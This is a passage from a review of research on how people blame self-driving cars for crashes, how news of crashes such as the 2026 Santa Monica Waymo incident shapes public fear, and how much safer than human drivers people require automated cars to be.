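Zhang and colleagues thought the bus might have served as a warning, since an alert person knows that passengers who have just got off may cross the road. The other emergencies, such as a child running out between parked cars, gave little warning, so avoiding a crash depended mostly on quick reactions. People expect humans to be better at reading a situation and machines to be better at reacting, and they may blame either one more for failing at what it is supposed to be good at.

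They tested this in a second experiment with 200 people, using pairs of stories that differed mainly in how much warning there was. In one pair, a pedestrian at the kerb either looked both ways before stepping into the road or stepped into it backwards. Participants tended to blame the human more when there was a clear warning and the machine more when there wasn't.

When Zhang and colleagues changed the warning, the pattern of blame also changed, which is direct evidence that expectations matter. But the effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.032). The worst outcome in their stories was an injury, so people might not make the same distinction after a death.

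Franklin and colleagues' results also count against it. They had expected people to be more lenient towards machines in novel situations, where human judgment should be an advantage, but people blamed the machine more there too. Zhang and colleagues reply that difficulty is too crude a measure, because only some kinds of difficulty favour humans. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove. Testing it would require asking people in advance which driver should cope better in each situation, then checking whether their answers predict blame.

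### Why the experiments disagree

*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024) presents Awad and colleagues' results as contrary to Liu and Du's. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two teams described different scenarios to participants, varying in who drove and who made a mistake.

| Experiment | Who drove | Who made a mistake | Who got more blame |
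|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and colleagues | A human or a machine, alone | The driver | The machine |
| Rachlinski and Wistrich, on fault | A human or a machine, alone | The driver and the pedestrian | The machine |
| Zhang and colleagues | A human or a machine, alone | Left partly open | Usually the machine, but the human if there was a clear warning |
| Awad and colleagues, two mistakes | Both, sharing control | Both | The human |
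| Beckers and colleagues | Both, sharing control | The car could not cope and the driver did not take over | The human |
| Awad and colleagues, one mistake | Both, sharing control | One of them | Whichever made the mistake |
| Liu and Du | Both, sharing control | One of them | The machine |

Blame seems to depend most on whether a human and the machine share control. When a human is supervising, people hold that person partly responsible and blame the machine less. A company that removes the supervisor from its cars should expect more blame for the same software mistake, because no human in the car shares it.

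Liu and Du's result differs from what Awad and colleagues found when only one driver made a mistake, and shared control does not explain the difference. In Awad and colleagues' version, one driver correctly stayed on course and the other wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. Making the mistake added about 60 points of blame, with no reliable difference between human and machine drivers. The most likely explanation is the wording, because Awad and colleagues described the same action for the human and the machine, whereas Liu and Du compared a malfunction with a lapse of attention. Liu and Du's result is therefore weaker evidence of a blame asymmetry than the experiments in which a human or a machine drives alone.

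Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, also found no general bias against machines. In their first two studies, people gave more blame to whichever party had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. In a third, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. This could help explain why a machine gets less blame when a human partner has also made a mistake.

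People also consider whether someone could have foreseen the harm, even if that person had no control over the car. In *Not in Control, but Liable?* (完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属, 2024), participants in China and South Korea held people riding in driverless cars more responsible for a crash than passengers in ordinary taxis. They thought that someone who chooses a driverless car should foresee what it might do, although they didn't think the riders had more control than taxi passengers. This held for robotaxis as well as private cars, so people may partly blame a customer who only booked a ride.

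Whether people are asked about the car or its manufacturer seems to matter less. Awad and colleagues asked some participants to rate the car and others to rate the company that made it, and the scores were similar. Beckers and colleagues asked participants to rate both, and both scored far below the driver. But none of these experiments named a real company, and people who already have an opinion of Tesla or Waymo may judge its cars differently.

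### Which causes researchers have tested

One proposed cause of the extra blame is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer's decisions even when they are more accurate than a person's. If this were the cause, people who distrusted self-driving cars should blame them most. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the technology before they read about any crashes, and found almost no relationship between trust and blame. Franklin and colleagues found that people who trusted automated cars more tended to blame them slightly more. The simplest version of the theory therefore looks wrong, although distrust could still play some part, since neither team changed anyone's level of trust.

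Franklin and colleagues asked participants whether they had thought a mistake was coming, and those who had read about machines were more likely to say yes. This seems to rule out one possible explanation for the weak relationship the study found, that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better. But the test is flawed because participants answered after reading several stories in which the car crashed. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard without believing that machines meet it, but they did not test this.

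Another possibility is that people feel frustrated when there is no person to punish. Awad and colleagues ask whether people who blame a machine want to punish the company behind it or just mean that the machine caused the death. None of the experiments here varied whether anyone could be punished. Rachlinski and Wistrich's judges had the same taxi company to hold liable in both versions and still treated the self-driving taxi more harshly, so the lack of someone to sue can't be the whole explanation, though the lack of an individual wrongdoer could still matter.

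Most drivers also believe that they drive better than average, which could make them reluctant to hand over control to a machine that is only as good as the average driver. It is less obvious why this belief would make them blame a machine more for a crash involving strangers, and none of these blame experiments tested whether it does. The belief probably matters more for how safe people want automated cars to be before they will use them.

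The evidence for emotion is somewhat better. Participants in Liu, Du and Xu's study had stronger negative feelings about crashes involving self-driving cars, which helped to account for why they rated those crashes as more serious. But the harsher judgment could instead have caused the feelings.

Rachlinski and Wistrich discuss other possible explanations, including unfamiliarity, hostility to corporations and betrayal aversion, which means disliking harm more when it comes from something meant to protect us. Their experiments show that judges treat self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers, but could not distinguish between these explanations. Hostility to corporations is unlikely to be the main one, since a company owned the taxi in both versions.

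Researchers have mostly measured possible causes instead of changing them. The main exceptions are Huang and colleagues, who changed the number of deaths people were used to, and Zhang and colleagues, who changed how much warning the driver had. Both found an effect, but neither explained the whole asymmetry.

Newer projects measure more of the possible causes separately. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) covers AI outside driving. Participants read about a person who gives an AI system a harmless goal, which the system then pursues by illegal means, and they rate foreseeability separately from causality and blame. *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, a set of randomised experiments registered in December 2025, is closer to the judges' task. Participants divide fault and set damages in six scenarios, and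 say how confident they are.

### Whether the harsher judgment is reasonable

One good reason to treat a machine's mistake as more serious than a human's is that every car running the same software may make it too, as with Cruise. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study seemed to reason this way about trust. Their trust in a particular automated car after a crash depended heavily on their trust in the technology generally, while their trust in a particular human driver depended more on what that driver had done.

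But this can't justify the extra weight that Huang and colleagues found. Their respondents knew how many people would die under each policy, so they had no hidden danger to infer. Someone who prefers policy B in the example above accepts ten more deaths overall so that fewer are caused by software.

It can be reasonable to expect different things of humans and machines, but only if the expectations are accurate. People seem to excuse a machine more readily than a human driver for failing to anticipate what someone will do. But this was the central failure of Uber's software in Tempe, and Uber's engineers were able to fix it, so leniency about that kind of mistake would have let the company off too lightly.

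The judges' damages awards are the hardest to defend. The judges knew that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates, and the company had already accepted liability. The judges only had to decide how much the victim's pain and suffering was worth, which does not depend on whether a person or a machine was driving.

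## How news of a crash changes public opinion

The participants in the blame experiments read about crashes that researchers had invented. People mostly hear about real crashes from the news and from each other, and few have any experience of their own to compare with what they hear. In February 2026, only 5% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had ever ridden in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

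### Dread, unfamiliarity and signals

The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *Perception of Risk* (1987), explained why people fear some hazards far more than the number of deaths would suggest. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on a long list of characteristics. Most of the differences between hazards came down to two dimensions:

- Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it harms.
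- Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe and poorly understood, or when its harm takes a long time to appear.

The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings, by contrast, mostly followed expected deaths per year.

Automated cars are clearly unfamiliar, but their place on the dread dimension is less obvious. A passenger can't control the car and a pedestrian never agreed to share the road with it, but a fatal crash typically kills one or two people rather than thousands. Driving oneself is familiar and feels controllable, especially to the 73% of American drivers who told the American Automobile Association (AAA) that they were better than average (Fortune, 2018).

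Slovic also thought that people judge an accident by what it suggests about future accidents, which he called its signal value. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) gives the example of a train wreck, which may kill many people but cause little public alarm because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause much more alarm because it suggests that nobody fully understands or controls the technology and that worse accidents may follow.

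Fearing self-driving cars more after a crash can be reasonable. Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles when one of them killed Elaine Herzberg, so her death was a large part of the evidence then available about how safe the cars were. Anyone who concluded that Uber's software was dangerous was right, as federal investigators later showed. The crash was weaker evidence that every other company's software was dangerous too.

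### How one crash spread

In their theory of the social amplification of risk, Kasperson and colleagues proposed that news media, institutions and conversation can enlarge the effects of an event far beyond its direct harm, or shrink them. Their examples of shrinking include smoking and driving without a seat belt, which kill many people without causing much alarm.

In this theory, amplification has two stages. First, information about the event passes through "stations", such as scientists, regulators, reporters, campaigners and friends. Each station passes on some details, drops others and adds an interpretation. Second, people and institutions respond, and their responses have further consequences, such as new regulations, lost sales or distrust of similar technologies. These consequences can become news and start the process again.

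A Waymo crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026 shows both stages, even though nobody was badly hurt. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the most careful account. At about 8:30 a.m., a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school and ran into the road in front of that car, from behind a large SUV. A Waymo with nobody inside was coming the other way at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. A Waymo worker in Michigan called 911.

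Waymo gave the first account of the crash. It told NHTSA the same day and later published a blog post, which Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) quotes. The post said the girl had "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind a double-parked SUV and the car had slowed to under 6 mph before touching her. The NTSB's account confirms the initial speed and the braking but gives no speed at impact. It describes the SUV as stopped in front of the girl's car and doesn't mention double parking.

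NHTSA, which opened an investigation on January 28, gave the second account of the crash. Its notice drew attention to different details: the school, the drop-off hour, the other children and the crossing guard. By the time national television picked up the story, the investigation was as much a part of the news as the crash, as in Good Morning America's *Federal officials investigate after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near elementary school* (2026).

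Kasperson and colleagues list four features of information that tend to increase alarm: how much of it there is, whether people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. There was little dispute about the basic facts in Santa Monica, but an empty car hitting a child outside her school is a powerful image. In a 2026 survey by the market researcher J.D. Power, 54% of consumers had high trust in self-driving vehicles to pick up food, but only 31% had high trust in them to transport children.

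The crash also seemed to be part of a pattern, which increased its signal value. It led to the second recent federal investigation of how Waymo's cars behaved near children (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School*, 2026). According to Education Week (2026), schools in Atlanta had recorded nine cases since May 2025 of Waymos illegally passing school buses, and the Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children rode school buses. It is not yet clear whether the car in Santa Monica did anything wrong, but anyone who had heard that Waymos had broken a rule meant to protect children had a reason to suspect that it did.

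*NHTSA opens investigation after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child in Santa Monica* (Awan, 2026), a trade-magazine article about the crash, was among the testimony submitted to Oregon's legislature.

Two federal agencies investigated a crash that caused minor injuries, which they would almost never do if a person had been driving. Some of this attention came from the crash already being well known, but it is also NHTSA's job to look for defects that many vehicles share.

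The theory is better at describing public reactions than predicting them, because it allows for concern to either grow or shrink and so is compatible with almost any reaction. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling" framework. A report published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE (2001), concluded that it was useful for raising research questions but did not fully explain the media's influence, partly because people compare what they read with their own knowledge and experience.

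### How much coverage each death gets

Researchers don't appear to have counted news stories per death for automated cars and human drivers, though it seems obvious that a death involving an automated car gets more coverage. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) predicts disproportionate coverage by analogy with plane crashes but doesn't measure it. Kasperson and colleagues cite older, more general evidence, a 1979 study of newspapers by Combs and Slovic, to support the claim that people's estimates of the main causes of death follow how much coverage each one gets.

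*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares California's mandatory reports of automated-car collisions with the AI Incident Database, a public archive based on media reports. Between January 2019 and February 2025, companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to the state, while the archive never recorded more than four incidents a month. Most collisions therefore probably get little attention, and the few that become famous are not typical. But the archive does not contain every news story, and the comparison covers all collisions, not just fatal ones.

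Even a good count of news stories per death would be hard to interpret. An automated system has caused only one death on record, in Tempe, so the average for automated cars would depend entirely on that case, which was newsworthy because it was the first.

### Fear after the fatal crashes

If news of a death makes people afraid, polls should show fear rising after the death and perhaps fading later. AAA's surveys of American drivers are the most useful for checking this because they go back to 2016. They ask whether drivers would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, would trust it, or are unsure.

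| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Major crash news since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | About three in four | |
| Early 2017 | 78% | Tesla Autopilot death, reported June 2016 |
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Uber and Tesla deaths, March 2018 |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2021 | 54% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise crash, October 2023 |
| 2025 | 61% | |

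The first death, of a Tesla driver whose car failed to avoid a truck while on Autopilot in May 2016, had little effect on public opinion. In AAA's next survey, 78% of respondents said they were afraid of self-driving cars, which Fortune (2017) described as unchanged from the year before. AAA ran that survey months after the news, so it could have missed a brief rise in fear, but two companies had run surveys sooner. The consultancy AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans in mid-July 2016, about two weeks after the news broke. Fortune reported that interest in self-driving cars had fallen by about three percentage points in six weeks, while awareness of them had risen by about ten. The Boston Consulting Group surveyed more than 1,500 people in the United States, Germany and China that month and found no significant change over the year.

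The news reached people without frightening many of them, which suggests that heavy coverage alone is not enough to cause fear. People may have been less afraid because the man who died had chosen to use Autopilot. Autopilot is also a driver-assistance system, not a self-driving one, but probably few people made that distinction. Even a research paper, *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), calls the crash the first recorded death involving a self-driving car.

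A few weeks after Herzberg's death in 2018, a survey of just over 1,000 adults found that 73% were afraid of self-driving cars, up from 63%, according to The Truth About Cars' *In Wake of Crashes, Public Confidence in Self-driving Cars Pulls a U-Turn*. Among millennials, the share rose from 49% to 64%. Herzberg was a pedestrian who had not chosen to take part in Uber's tests, which may explain why her death had a greater effect than the Tesla driver's.

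A ten-point rise is too large to be just sampling error. AAA gave a margin of error of 4.4 points for its 2025 survey of 888 people, which implies a margin of about six points when comparing two surveys of that size. But the rise may not have been entirely due to Herzberg's death. A Tesla driver also died in California that month, after a crash with Autopilot on. Fear had also fallen by 15 points during 2017 for no obvious reason, so the late 2017 figure may have been unusually low. Even after the rise, slightly fewer people were afraid than in early 2017.

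The largest rise in the series, from 55% to 68%, is even harder to attribute to a particular crash. AAA published that survey in March 2023, seven months before the Cruise crash, and fear was two points lower in the first survey after the crash. Teslarati reports that Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, mentioned high-profile crashes when explaining the loss of trust. Some of these may have involved driver assistance, which many people confuse with self-driving. In the 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*.

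### Whether the fear faded

The fear that followed the Tempe crash seems to have faded within about three years. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reported that 71% of people surveyed were still afraid in early 2019, but the share had dropped to 54% by 2021. Fear rose again in 2023 and has fallen more slowly since. In 2025 it was still six percentage points higher than in 2022.

But fear may not have fallen as much between 2019 and 2021 as the surveys suggest. In early 2017, 19% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car and only 4% were unsure, according to Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017). In 2025, 13% would trust one and 26% were unsure, InsideEVs reported. Uncertainty grew this much even as the cars became more common, which suggests that AAA changed how it offered "unsure" as an answer. If so, some people who once said they were afraid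 may now say they are unsure.

One way to check is to leave out everyone who was unsure. Of the drivers who gave a definite answer in early 2017, 78 ÷ (78 + 19), or about 80%, were afraid. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives the share who would trust the car in later years, so the same calculation is possible for them:

| AAA survey | Afraid | Would trust | Afraid, leaving out the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
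| Early 2017 | 78% | 19% | 80% |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | 79% |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | 88% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% | 82% |

On this measure, fear was about the same in 2025 as in 2017, though it rose and partly fell in between. The calculation is rough because people who are unsure may lean either way.

A separate set of annual surveys also suggests that Americans have not become more comfortable with self-driving cars. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that comfort with robotaxis and privately owned self-driving cars declined over that period among licensed drivers who knew something about vehicle automation. These drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways, so they weren't simply turning against automation. They also came to prefer driver assistance. The surveys asked the same questions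 each year and used samples designed to be nationally representative, but because they were annual, it is hard to link the decline to any one crash.

### Opinion in 2026

Several organisations polled Americans in the months after the Santa Monica crash. They asked different questions, so their percentages cannot be compared directly with each other or with AAA's.

| Poll | People asked | Question | Answer |
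|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | US adults | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
| Arizona State University, February and March | 8,567 US adults | Comfort riding alone in one | 25% comfortable |
| University of Southern California (USC), February to May | 1,280 Los Angeles County residents | Safety from crashes | 9% consider them safe |
| YouGov, May | 1,112 US adult citizens | Enthusiasm for developing driverless cars | 32% very or somewhat enthusiastic |

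The Arizona State figures come from Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*, the Los Angeles figures from MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), and the last row from YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026). Across these sources, between a quarter and a third of Americans feel positive about riding in driverless cars or developing them.

These polls can't show how the Santa Monica crash changed opinion, because pollsters didn't survey the same people, or even use the same question, shortly before it. Pavlov's *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* reports that J.D. Power's yearly confidence index was 39 out of 100 in 2026, the same as two years earlier and two points higher than in 2023. A yearly index could miss a short-lived reaction, but there is no sign of a lasting drop in confidence. Knowing more about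 the technology did not seem to raise confidence, which stayed the same from 2024 to 2026 while the share of people who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58%.

YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' general impression of Waymo got worse during 2026, even as more of them would consider using it. Demand can therefore grow while a company's reputation among the general public worsens, at least while only a small minority of people are customers.

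People can also fear self-driving cars and still expect them to succeed. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that in AAA's 2019 survey, only 19% of people were comfortable with the idea of family members riding in a self-driving car, but 55% thought most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that in November 2026, most Londoners were uncomfortable with the cars but tended to think they would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

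### Living near robotaxis and riding in them

Waymo had driven tens of millions of driverless miles in Los Angeles by the time of the USC survey, yet residents rated automated cars as less safe from crashes than any other form of transport. This gives little support to the idea that unfamiliarity causes much of the fear, and that people will become less afraid as the cars become a normal sight. The researchers said it was unclear whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or worried about how other drivers would react to it.

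The same residents did see one safety advantage in having no driver. About 23% considered driverless cars safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber or Lyft. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%.

Los Angeles is still a weak test because only 5% of residents had used a robotaxi in the previous year, so most knew the cars only from the street and the news. A proper comparison would ask the same question in similar cities with and without robotaxis, ideally before and after a service opened. Companies may also choose to launch in places where people already like the technology.

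The difference between riders and non-riders is much larger. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of people who had ridden in a self-driving car would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who hadn't. They conclude that experience "strongly shapes attitudes", and Kasperson and colleagues also thought that direct experience could reassure people. Experience may have this effect, but people who are terrified of driverless cars rarely choose to ride in one, so part of the difference may have existed before the rides.

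Riders also differ from non-riders in age and education. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. Among people with graduate degrees, 18.1% had ridden in one, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education or an associate degree. Men, and people who were younger, richer or more educated, were more comfortable with the cars in general.

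Self-selection could explain the whole gap. About 7% of adults had ridden, and 72% of those riders were comfortable, so comfortable riders made up about 5% of all adults. Nearly 25% of all adults were comfortable, so even if riding had never changed anyone's mind, enough people would already have liked the idea to account for every comfortable rider.

People who had ridden in a self-driving vehicle were just as likely as those who hadn't to want to be able to take control if something went wrong, and to want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI.

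Even if riding caused the entire 51-point gap, it can have shifted national opinion by less than four points so far, because only 7% of adults have ridden. To measure the actual effect of riding, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group of people who had never ridden, then compare the two halves' opinions afterwards.

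## How much safer people require the cars to be

A few researchers have tried to measure how much safer than human drivers automated cars must be before people say they would accept them. Polls about fear don't measure this. The researchers took their methods from an older debate about how much risk people will accept from technology in general.

### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records to infer how much risk people accept. He assumed that society finds, through trial and error, an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. He estimated the risks and benefits of several activities and plotted them against each other.

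*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein) summarises two of Chauncey Starr's conclusions. The first is that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes about eight times the risk acceptable. The second is that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from hazards they don't choose, such as food preservatives. If the second conclusion applies to robotaxis, passengers would accept far more risk than pedestrians.

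The figure of 1,000 rests on very little data. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's numbers and found only four points on his curve for involuntary risks: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had placed the point for natural hazards arbitrarily because he had not estimated their benefit. When Otway and Cohen left it out, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary risk. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio could describe the gap between them. They still thought choice and control mattered, but called any numerical ratio based on these data speculative.

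A more basic objection is that people may put up with a risk without finding it acceptable. Someone who can't get to work without a car will drive even if they think the roads are too dangerous. In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, including Slovic, asked people directly how much risk they found acceptable. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands judged 30 activities and technologies, and generally thought current risks were too high. Accident records may therefore show how much risk people tolerate, which may be well above the level they would choose.

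Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online, but excluded eight who had not read the instructions. Participants first rated either the risks or the benefits of each activity, then said how much safer it would have to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. On average, participants wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer if they had rated risks and 4.7 times safer if they had rated benefits.

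Participants also wanted ordinary cars to be several times safer. The exact multiples are doubtful, though, because the same people wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer but, on average, wanted almost no change in the risk from handguns.

### Four to five times as safe

The best-known number for automated cars comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), a survey of 499 people in China. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and randomly assigned them to questions about either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Each person rated a series of death rates, ranging from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". Nobody had to name a required safety level.

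The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a curve to each group's answers. They then compared the death rates that the same share of each group would accept. Half of the people asked about human-driven vehicles would accept about 2.1 deaths a year per million people, while half of those asked about self-driving vehicles would accept only 0.5:

2.1 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 4.2

Repeating the calculation for acceptance rates from 30% to 80% gave an average of 4.7. The claim that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars is based on that average.

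In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent used the same method with 549 people in South Korea and got an average of 5.5. They also analysed the Chinese answers about less serious crashes. For injuries, the ratio was 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries.

The Chinese survey also produced a much more demanding figure. China's actual road death rate, about 188 per million people a year by a WHO estimate, was 376 times the rate that half of the respondents would accept from self-driving vehicles. But it was also about 90 times the rate that half would accept from human-driven ones, so most of the 376-fold gap reflects a reluctance to call any road deaths acceptable. Only the remaining factor of about four is specific to automation.

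In a follow-up in South Korea, 120 people with an average age of 20 read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They were about as willing to accept its risks as an earlier group had been to accept those of an ordinary taxi, with both groups averaging 4.6 on a ten-point scale. Their willingness to ride was slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues take this to confirm the four-to-five figure. But they didn't test a taxi two or three times as safe, so the result suggests that five times is enough but doesn't show that it is necessary.

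The participants still felt more fear and dread about the safer self-driving taxi than the earlier group had about the human-driven one. A car can apparently be safe enough for people to accept its risks and still frighten them.

### Safer than the average driver, or than oneself

In the first study of *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative YouGov sample how much safer than the average human driver a ride would have to be before they would take it. Half were asked about a self-driving car from Uber or Lyft, and half about a human driver working for the same companies. They answered on a slider from 0%, meaning the average accident rate, to 100%, meaning no accidents.

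Only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Respondents were also less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with a human driver when both were 75% safer than average, or both 90% safer.

The same people thought highly of their own driving. Their median estimate was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who rated themselves higher also required the car to be safer, and self-rating predicted the level of safety they required better than age or gender did.

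The third study is evidence against the idea that people demand so much from the cars because they overrate their own driving. In May 2018, two months after the Uber crash, Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people wrongly believe they are better than average. This lowered participants' ratings of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the standard they set for human drivers, but had no significant effect on the standard they set for self-driving cars.

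On average, participants in that study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. They wanted an above-average driver in both cases, but required the self-driving car to rank 11 percentile points higher.

### Why the answers differ

| Survey | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox-Glassman and Weber | The present risk of ordinary motor vehicles | Should be 4.7 or 7.9 times safer |
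| Liu and colleagues, China | Yearly death rates across society | Self-driving vehicles should be 4.7 times as safe as human-driven ones |
| Liu and colleagues, South Korea | Yearly death rates across society | Self-driving vehicles should be 5.5 times as safe |
| Shariff and colleagues, first study | Accidents avoided, when choosing a ride | 11% would ride if the car were 10% safer |
| Shariff and colleagues, third study | Rank among drivers, when choosing a ride | The car should be safer than 79% of drivers |

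Some of the disagreement comes only from the arithmetic of converting between percentages and multiples. A car with 75% fewer crashes is four times as safe, because it has a quarter as many, and one with 90% fewer is ten times as safe. Similarly, "four to five times as safe" means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. A small movement near the top of a percentage slider can therefore greatly change how safe someone is asking the car to be.

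When a car's safety is given as a percentile, its crash rate depends on how much drivers differ. A car safer than 79% of drivers might have half the average crash rate or a tenth of it. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people in their first study misread the slider as a percentile. Someone who wanted a car safer than three-quarters of drivers would then have chosen 75% and unintentionally asked for one four times as safe as average.

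The researchers switched to percentiles in their second study, but its wording was also confusing. The question was how much safer a self-driving car would have to be before people would buy one, and its examples used the lifetime chance of dying in a crash. The answer scale was instead about riding in a car that was safer than a certain percentage of drivers.

The surveys also ask about different decisions. Someone can refuse to ride in a self-driving car but accept others using one, or ride in one for convenience while thinking the government should have required the cars to be safer. None of these answers directly measures how safe the cars would have to be for people to allow them on the road.

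People's behaviour provides a partial check on the surveys. Waymo now completes hundreds of thousands of rides a week in California, so many people are willing to use its cars. But this evidence has the same weakness that Fischhoff and colleagues saw in Starr's. Passengers may not know how safe the cars are, and their choices don't show what the pedestrians around them would accept.

### The cost of waiting

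Meeting a strict standard takes time, and people die in ordinary cars in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated the number of these deaths. It compared allowing automated cars onto the consumer market when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Cars that are 75% safer are four times as safe as the average driver, close to what people in China and South Korea seemed to want.

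According to a report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions tested. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some cases it led to more than half a million extra deaths.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios:

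| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Reach about 90% safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Very few of the 1.1 million lives would be saved while the cars were only slightly better than people. As a rough illustration, if deaths are proportional to miles driven, cars that were 10% safer than people and drove 5% of the miles would have prevented about 180 of the 36,640 US road deaths in 2025. Cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of the miles would have prevented about 26,000. Early introduction saves so many lives in the model mainly because it brings forward the time when the cars are both common and very safe.

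The result therefore depends on how quickly the cars improve and spread. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users have to enter these assumptions themselves, along with how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become and whether older automated cars can be upgraded. Trying hundreds of combinations is a good way to handle uncertainty about these inputs. But if the cars are safer than people from the first day and only get better, waiting is unlikely to save more lives than introducing them right away.

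Three of the assumptions are open to question:

- **Learning from driving.** In 2017, companies had small test fleets with human operators, and RAND argued that widespread use would make the cars improve faster. Waymo has since driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, and without selling a car to the public. Companies can evidently get a lot of experience before a mass launch, which weakens the case for allowing one early.
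- **The 90% ceiling.** RAND notes that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. But Shariff and colleagues point out that some of those crashes would have happened even without the error, and that automated cars can cause new kinds of crash.
- **Public reaction.** If only about one person in nine will ride in a car that is 10% safer, allowing it on the market may not get many people to use it. The early scenario does allow for this to some extent, because it assumes that most buyers are sceptical at first and that the cars take 40 years to reach 80% of miles.

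A crash could also turn the public against the cars. Kalra told RAND that a major backlash could stop the industry and cause "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". She thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Liu and colleagues also favour a compromise, because they expect a lenient policy to provoke a backlash and a strict one to keep the cars from gaining experience on the road.

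Kalra's husband was the president and co-founder of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. He had also worked on Google's driverless cars. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the work.

### Reasons for a stricter standard

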